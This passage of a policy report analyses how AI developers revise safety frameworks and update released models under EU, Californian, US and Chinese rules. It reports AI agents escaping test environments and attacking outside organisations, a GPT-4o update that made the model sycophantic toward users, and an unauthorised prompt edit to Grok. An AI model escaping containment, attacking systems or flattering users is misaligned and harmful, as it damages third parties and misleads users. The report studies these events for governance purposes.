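The revision on insiders shows how a small edit can reduce protection. Anthropic's security standard had excluded from its scope only those insiders working for a highly sophisticated state. In version 2.2, the company changed a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Anthropic (2026) called this a "minor revision". It reasoned that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that only a few employees might be capable of stealing a model. That reasoning may be correct, but a regulator using the European rule would only be notified of the change and might not question it.

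The European rule would also delay some improvements. For example, giving the trust a veto over reviewers makes outside review more independent, but it would need approval first because it changes who is accountable for what. The Australian test avoids most of this problem but leaves the first judgement to the organisation. Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, so it could have classified the removal of its pause commitment, the most disputed revision, as an improvement and notified the regulator without seeking approval. Whether the removal needed approval would then have depended on the company's own view of the disputed question.

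A regulator would have an advantage in judging both major revisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each made some safeguards depend on what rivals do, but neither can see much of its rivals' internal work. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its two situations applies. The AI Office receives unredacted Frameworks from several developers and could compare them.

### Would approval lock in poor frameworks?

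Developers wrote their early frameworks with little experience, and some of the rules worked badly. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company reported that it had completed its latest round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was well below each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks. If these revisions had needed approval, a slow regulator could have kept the weaker methods in use.

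Frequent revision would add to the delay. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If 15 developers each made five revisions a year, the AI Office would have to approve 75 revisions a year. The same experts supported a call to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff, although they were not proposing that it approve anything.

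The usual answer is to require prior approval only for changes that weaken a framework. A developer could add a safeguard or lower a risk threshold immediately, as an airline can with an urgent safety amendment. It would need approval before removing a test, narrowing a safeguard or making a commitment conditional. The old rule would stay in force during the review, so a delay would not reduce users' protection. Under this approach, Anthropic could have started publishing Risk Reports in February 2026 while a regulator considered the removal of the pause commitment.

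This answer depends on someone recognising a weakening change, and short descriptions do not always reveal one. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could mean a higher threshold or a lower one. In version 3.1, Anthropic made what it regarded as a minor clarification, that the threshold for automated AI research referred to doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not double the pace of progress, since research also depends on computing power, so the chosen reading probably sets a higher bar.

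The six-month testing interval is another difficult case, because the looser rule may have produced better tests. A regulator that held back every relaxation would have delayed this one, and Anthropic would have had to run perhaps one more hurried round of tests while it waited. Wrongly allowing a harmful relaxation could do more damage, because people would lose the protection until someone noticed. This is a reason to hold doubtful cases briefly, provided that the regulator has a deadline and enough staff to meet it.

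A more serious problem is that companies would have a reason to make fewer commitments, or vaguer ones, if they needed permission to withdraw them. Anthropic already describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not "hard commitments". The Code requires each Framework to define risk levels and the safeguards for each, so developers can't omit those subjects, but they still choose the levels. An approval rule would therefore work better if regulators also set some minimum content.

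Such a rule would also need a firmer legal basis than the Code, because signing is voluntary and a developer that disliked it could withdraw. Anthropic's policy suggests that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. That would be a stronger arrangement than the one Anthropic works under.

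## Updating a released model and its report

A developer must do more before changing a released model than before rewriting its Framework. If the change undermines the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the Code requires a full risk assessment before release. But the AI Office does not approve the result, and it may not see the updated Model Report until people are already using the changed model. The developer is also the first to decide whether a change needs an assessment. In 2025 OpenAI released an update after its tests missed the main fault, and someone changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot without review.

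### Listing in advance what would void the justification

Measure 7.2 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to explain in its Model Report why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed. The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

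Suppose a developer argues that its model adds little to the risk of biological weapons. The model scores 40% on a laboratory-planning test on which experts score 70%, a filter blocks 99% of dangerous test requests, and the model cannot order materials online. The developer could state that its argument would no longer hold if the model scored above 55%, the filter's block rate fell below 97%, or the model gained access to any purchasing tool. If any of these happened, the developer could hardly claim that the argument still held.

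The list commits the developer before it knows which updates it will want to release. However, the Code does not require the conditions to be measurable. A developer that wrote "a substantial increase in biological capability" could argue much more easily later about whether an update met that condition. The AI Office could object to a vague list, but it might not see the list until the day of release.

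The Model Report also gives the AI Office some warning of later changes. Under Measure 7.3, the developer describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and what new safeguards it plans to add. The drafters accepted that such plans may change. However, the developer does not have to give notice of a particular update before releasing it.

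### Grounds for updating the report

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute. Propensities are a model's tendencies, affordances are what its setup allows it to do, and inference compute is the computing power it uses to answer.
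- People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because test methods have improved.

A developer may need to update the report for a model it has not changed. For example, hospitals might start relying on a chatbot that its developer assessed as a writing aid, or researchers might find a way to draw out abilities that the original tests missed.

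The Code does not define "materially", so it can be read in two ways. Suppose further training raises the model in the earlier example from 40% to 50% on the laboratory test. That looks like a material increase in capability, which is one of the five grounds. But the developer could argue that its justification is intact because the score is still below its limit of 55%. This second reading would spare the developer an assessment, but the first fits the text better because the Code presents a material change in capability as an example of sufficient grounds.

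If the developer did not cause the problem by changing the model, it should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. The Code sets no number of days for this, but it does for reporting serious incidents. A developer must send an initial report within two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within 10 days for a death.

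### Assessing a deliberate change before release

The strictest rule applies when a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report. It must finish both the update and the underlying risk assessment before making the change available on the market. This assessment has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one, including by testing the model.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
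4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The developer does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For example, if it gives a model a new tool for searching computer networks, it must examine the risk of cyberattacks again, but it may be able to reuse its work on biological weapons.

New tests can take weeks. The Code says evaluators should have enough time to do their work properly, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that updates its model every month or two therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that a change does not require an assessment. Developers must also run quicker tests at points they set in their Frameworks, such as after a certain amount of extra training, and these may show that a supposedly minor update needs a closer look.

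The rule resembles the one for air traffic services, where a provider must also complete its safety argument before changing its system. But an air traffic authority learns of the change in advance and can choose to examine the argument before the change is made, while the AI Office has no such step.

The rule on deliberate changes also applies only to changes that reach the market, which in the AI Act means commercial supply in the EU. It does not cover a version that only the developer's own staff use. The developer would still have to update its report within a reasonable time if the internal version undermined the report's justification.

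### The six-monthly update

A developer must also give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, after another full assessment. It does not have to do so if any of these exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
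- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk that the developer has identified.

The regular update can catch small changes that add up, even if none of them seemed to need an assessment by itself. The exception for an imminent release makes sense because there is little point in reassessing a model that will soon no longer be at the frontier. However, the Code does not explain what happens if the developer postpones the new model. The developer could then miss the six-month deadline for the old model and have no report on a new one to submit in place of the overdue update.

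### When the AI Office sees the update

The AI Office must normally have access to the Model Report by the day a developer first releases a model. An updated report is due within five business days after the developer confirms it internally. The following invented case shows how the dates can fall.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 February 2027 | The developer finishes its assessment and confirms the updated report |
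| Tuesday 2 February | It releases the changed model |
| Monday 8 February | Normal deadline for giving the AI Office access to the report |
| Monday 1 March | Latest deadline if the developer delays the report by 15 business days |

People could be using the changed model for six days before the AI Office sees the report, or for 27 days if there is a delay.

Under Measure 7.7, a developer can delay a report by up to 15 business days only if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must also provide an interim report "without delay", containing its justification, the conditions that would void that justification, the account of its decision, and any information on how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not contain the test results, a description of the safeguards or the system prompt. The AI Office could therefore have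 the developer's conclusions weeks before it has the evidence to check them.

The wording leaves two points about these dates unclear. One is when the 15 days begin. The table counts them from the normal deadline, because the Code allows a delay in providing the report. If they ran from the day of confirmation instead, the deadline would be 22 February.

The other is whether a developer can release a change after completing the report update but before confirming it. The Code requires the update to be complete before release, but the five-day period starts only when the update has received the developer's internal approvals. Suppose the developer treats the report as complete on 1 February, releases the model the next day and obtains the last approval on 12 February. The AI Office might have to wait until 19 February even without a formal delay. A stricter reading is that a report still awaiting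 approval is not complete. The Code's instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks favours this reading.

### Similarly safe or safer models

A developer can avoid some work by comparing a model with a "safe reference model". This helps, for example, when it releases a smaller and cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. Appendix 2 of the Code sets three conditions for treating the new version as similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk:

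- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could cause harm.
- The new version scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and there is no other reason to expect one.

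The developer must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error. The test covers more than ability, since a version with the same scores but a weaker filter could fail the third condition.

If a version passes for a particular risk, the developer does not need outside evaluators to test that risk. If it passes for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. But a deliberate change that undermines the justification still needs a full assessment before release.

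The reference model must usually have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report. The developer must also know enough about the model, which is presumed under the Code if the developer built it. However, a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been assessed to the Code's standard, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

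Risk could also increase gradually if a developer compared each new version with the one before. Suppose a reference model scores 60 on a test, and the developer disregards an increase of one point as minor. After 10 versions, the score could reach 70. If the developer always used the original reference model, the highest score it could disregard would stay at 61. The Code appears to prevent the first method, because a reference model must have completed a full assessment, and a version excused from parts of it has not. The Code would be clearer if it explicitly prohibited such chains of comparisons.

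If a reference model loses its status, for instance because an incident reveals an unacceptable risk, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for a model in service, though the developer may have to update the report sooner for other reasons.

### Classifying five kinds of update

The same kind of change can be trivial or serious, so knowing the kind is not enough to decide whether it needs an assessment. For each of five common kinds of change, the table gives an invented example that needs an assessment and one that does not.

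| Change | Probably needs a full assessment before release | Probably does not |
|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Training on security exercises makes the model much better at breaking into networks | Training corrects how the model lays out tables, and its test scores stay the same |
| New tool | A model that could only write code can now run it on live servers | A model that is already good at arithmetic gets a calculator |
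| More inference compute | Ten times as much computing power lets the model complete attacks that it used to abandon | The increase stays within the range that testers have already covered |
| New system prompt | The model no longer asks users to confirm risky actions | The prompt gives the product's new name |
| Loosened filter | Users can get virology advice that the filter used to block, and the report relied on that filter | The filter stops blocking harmless requests by mistake, and still blocks dangerous ones in tests |

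The Code includes the first three kinds of change in its examples of how a model can change materially. It does not include changes to system prompts and filters, but the general test still applies to them. The Code's glossary treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. This would count against a developer's claim that a filter is separate software and that changing it does not change the model.

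The Model Report must include the system prompt, so any edit to the prompt makes the report inaccurate. However, the developer has to update the report early only if the edit undermines the report's justification. The AI Office could therefore be reading an old prompt for months.

This approach is closer to Australia's safety-effect test than to the European list for airlines, and it shares the Australian test's weakness. A developer that loosened a filter while adding closer monitoring might conclude that the risk had not increased and release the change without telling the AI Office.

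### When an update becomes a new model

In EU law, a model can have a new name and still be the same model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that builds its general capabilities. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards is part of that lifecycle, whether before or after release. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the result as "never a new model".

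The rule is different when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵.

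The Commission acknowledged that few modifications may currently reach this limit. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers report having seen institutions quickly and materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the computing power. Their observation is not systematic, but it is a good reason not to judge an update's importance by computing power alone.

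If every later version counts as the same model, the most important consequence for the original developer may be a later reporting deadline. The AI Office may receive the report on a major upgrade days after release instead of by the day of release, because the upgrade is only an update. The Office could respond that "model" in the Code sometimes means a particular version, so a major new version needs its own report by the day of release, but the Code does not settle which reading is right.

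Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the AI Act. The Commission applies this transition period to a model's entire lifecycle, so a developer could update an older model in early 2027 and still be within it. However, a signatory to the Code may have promised to follow the Code sooner.

Further training can also bring a model under the stricter rules. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations is below the 10²⁵ threshold for presumed systemic risk. If its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁴ operations to improve it, the total passes the threshold, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

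The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not present systemic risks. If the Commission agrees, it releases the developer from the extra duties. If the facts behind that decision later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. This is the closest the guidelines come to aviation's system, in which a regulator makes a formal judgement and reconsiders it after a change.

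The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, although they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### California's rule for modified models

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training. The report must include the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

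The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. One company could use a threshold based on computing power and another could use test scores, so the same update might need a report from only one of them. The public can still compare the two methods, whereas in the EU the AI Office sees the full Framework but the public may see only a summary.

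California's deadline is stricter than the Code's, because the report must be public by the time of release. The requirements for the report's contents are less demanding, since summaries are enough and the developer can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. A developer that deliberately presented a dangerous upgrade as harmless could also breach the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

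### The Commission's powers after release

A developer can release an update without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can act once the update is in service. It can demand information, test the model, require new safeguards, or request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 10 August 2026, an implementing regulation has governed how the Commission gains access to models, appoints independent experts and conducts proceedings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

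According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, with formal powers available if these are not enough. The dialogues could cover an update before its release if the developer chose to raise it. They could prevent some problems faster than a formal procedure would, but the developer is free to release the update while they continue.

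The AI Office also needs staff who can read the reports and test the models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for enforcement. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A shortage would matter even under a system of notices, because notices protect people only if staff have time to read them.

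The European Commission may soon open its first formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

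The inquiries concern AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission asked for more details in October, including whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to these cases. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would have a stronger argument if the model being tested was a new version of one already on the market, because its guidelines treat both as the same model. If the exemption covers such testing anyway, the Commission might have little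 control over an update until its release.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The fullest account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognised that this could raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

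The update combined several post-training changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. In its early assessment, OpenAI judged that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

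OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update reached a very large number of people in only a few days.

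The Code did not yet exist. If it had applied, its rule on deliberate changes might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI believed the update was fairly subtle and the tests supported this. Sycophancy is not one of the Code's four named systemic risks, although developers must consider risks to public mental health when identifying other systemic risks. Even if OpenAI had updated its Model Report on 24 April, it would have had until the start of May to give the report to the AI Office, after it had withdrawn the update.

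A regulator's review before release might not have caught the problem either. The regulator would have seen the same favourable results and could have helped only by taking the testers' doubts more seriously or asking why there was no test for sycophancy. The case therefore supports better testing more strongly than it supports prior approval. It also shows the value of keeping the previous version ready, since OpenAI could restore it without first working out exactly what had gone wrong.

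The type of change is a poor basis for a rule, as the emergency change to the system prompt shows. If every new prompt had needed a full assessment, OpenAI would have had to leave the problem in place longer. The Code lets a developer make a protective change at once, because reducing a risk does not weaken the argument that the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance, and its release notes had contained too little about the changes. It announced that it would explain even subtle updates publicly, test for sycophancy before releases, let volunteers try some updates early and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Every update does reach many people, but a developer still has to decide which updates need the most scrutiny.

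### xAI's prompt changes

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X, adding an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began making claims about "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* quotes xAI calling the change an "unauthorized modification".

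The change bypassed xAI's review process for prompts. Users noticed the strange replies, and the problem ended within a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had gained such extensive access or why nobody had noticed at first.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February 2025, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company's review process therefore failed to prevent a second incident three months later.

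After the May incident, xAI promised to add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts so that the public could "give feedback to every prompt change" (quoted by IT-Online). Outsiders can now compare one version with the next, but this helps less if someone changes the prompt in use without updating the published copy.

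The Code would fit this case poorly because its rule on deliberate changes assumes that a company has decided to make a change and can assess it first. Requiring a regulator's approval would have the same weakness, since a person who ignores the company's own review would probably ignore the regulator's too. Technical controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve each edit, would have been a more direct protection.

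It is also unclear whether the altered prompt created a systemic risk. The Code covers harmful manipulation of large populations, and a hidden instruction on a social network could be used for that. Here, the replies were so out of place that users quickly noticed them. A subtler instruction could have influenced more people before anyone complained.

Other EU laws can apply to harm from a chatbot even if the Code does not. The Commission has been formally investigating X over Grok since January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the investigation began after doctored sexual images, and material that may have shown child sexual abuse, appeared on X. The Commission can pursue the case without showing that a model update caused the harm or that anyone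 misclassified a change.

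## Submitting a model to a government before release in the United States and China

Under the EU's Code, people can use an updated model before the AI Office has read the report on it. The United States and China both have procedures that let officials examine a model before release. The American procedure is formally voluntary, and the government has not published its detailed rules. China's is compulsory for many services offered to the public, but it focuses on a model's output and is much clearer about first launches than about later versions.

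### What the American order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and gave security agencies 60 days to set up a review of AI models before release. The official text is Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 provides for these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
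2. A developer can ask whether a model it is developing meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select these partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

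The order adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The benchmark is also classified, so a developer may be unable to tell on its own whether its model is covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". An airline, by contrast, can check most planned changes against a published list.

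In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* follows this wording, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 March 2027, the government's access could begin on 30 January. The order does not limit how long the partners may then have exclusive access, and it does not require the government to reach a decision when the 30 days end.

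An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, so access in the same example would have begun on 1 December 2026. Under the draft, a developer that released a model every three months could have had one under review almost all the time.

### Two interventions in June 2026

The government intervened in two releases before it had finished the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) describes an instruction to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, possibly because a company can't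 easily check the nationality of every person who uses a public chatbot. The government restored access after weeks of negotiation, during which it worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security.

The next model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company released on 26 June to about 20 partners instead of the public. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for a month. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios went further, saying the government had to approve each customer.

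The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, then carried out more tests. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about six weeks after the previews began.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for the wider launch (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this in the same article, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

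A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were now deciding which organisations could use new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early users. One of CNBC's sources said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval, and the White House again said it gave no approvals. CNBC's sources are anonymous, but OpenAI confirmed in a statement that it had agreed to a government request to limit a release.

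### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with selected companies.

Much of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. This scope may be broader than that of the order, whose benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. While the government reviews a model, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part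 in the review, and no single office is in charge.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. The article notes that open models do not yet match the best American ones, which is a reason to review them less. But CNBC reported in July that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

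A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release but cannot recall every copy of an open one, so a review before release would be especially useful for a dangerous open model. But a voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," a policy consultant said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

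Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, which have seen the rules, over smaller developers, which mostly have not. The campaign group Protect Democracy also sued for the government's records and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

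### Is it licensing in practice?

*What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, is an early version of the argument that Trump's order in effect requires preapproval. The writer recalls predicting, when Trump signed the order, that it would create a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and counts the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

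Adam Conner makes the fullest case in an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. In June the government showed that it could force a company to withdraw a model. Two weeks later OpenAI gave up its planned open launch, and Conner thinks it had certainly noticed what had happened to Anthropic. On this view, a company is not acting voluntarily if it would risk losing its product by refusing.

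The White House responds that the order prohibits mandatory licensing and that companies decide for themselves. An American developer that skips the review breaks no duty in the order. This is an important legal difference from aviation, where an airline that skips a required approval breaks the rules.

For GPT-5.6, Conner's description seems right in substance. OpenAI had planned to release the model openly, waited at the government's request, and released it after the government had finished more tests. OpenAI also objected in public to the process becoming the "long-term default", which suggests the delay was not its own idea. But GPT-5.6 is a single release, made before the framework existed. The case against Anthropic shows that the government can remove a model it considers dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen to a company that simply declined to submit one.

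It is harder to judge how the system has worked since August, because the government publishes little about its reviews. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The law clearly allows developers to release a model without a review, but the limited public information makes it much less certain whether they can do so in practice.

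### Does an updated version need another review?

The American government has not said publicly whether it expects developers to resubmit a reviewed model after updating it. The order does not mention updates, and the published accounts of the framework do not answer the question.

The order's wording can support either reading. It refers to models "under development", which could include the next version of a released model, and its threshold depends on a model's capabilities, not its name. An update that made a model much better at breaking into computers could therefore bring it under the order. But the sentence about licensing refers to "new AI models", which suggests the drafters were thinking mainly of first releases.

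Officials asked companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, according to Axios. This reduces the risk that a developer changes a model between review and launch, as Boeing did when it expanded MCAS during certification. It does not address changes made after launch.

The government let Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 return after the company had strengthened their security. If Anthropic later loosened those protections, the reason for restoring access might no longer hold, even though the models' capabilities would be the same. An aviation authority could have made the protections a condition of its approval, so that removing them required its consent. No published document shows whether Anthropic accepted any such condition.

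If every update needed a review, a developer that released one every two months and gave the government the full 30 days each time would have a version under review for about half the year. The order lets developers ask the NSA whether any model under development is covered. Asking about a new version would reduce a developer's uncertainty, but the developer still would not know whether the government expected to hear about smaller changes.

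In September, six companies signed a four-point agreement with the White House that focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the agreement nonbinding. Auditors could check how a company handles updates, but that would not amount to submitting the updates to the government.

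### China's security assessment and filing

China regulates generative AI mainly as a public information service. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". In plainer words, these are services through which people can express or influence opinions, or that could move large numbers of people to act. Officials read the phrase broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The usual procedure has four steps:

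1. The provider assesses its training data, its model and its safeguards.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, can test the service, and passes the case to the national CAC.
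4. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and gives it a filing number.

By the end of 2024 the CAC had listed 302 services. A company that builds an app on a listed model can usually register it with the local CAC office through a simpler procedure.

In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published the standard that providers have to meet, the Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service. It lists 31 risks, ranging from content that threatens the political system to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. If it checks by hand, it must draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.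 The second limit stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse almost everything.

These tests have a different purpose from the American benchmark. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass them, and one that poses no danger to a power grid could fail because of its answers on Chinese history.

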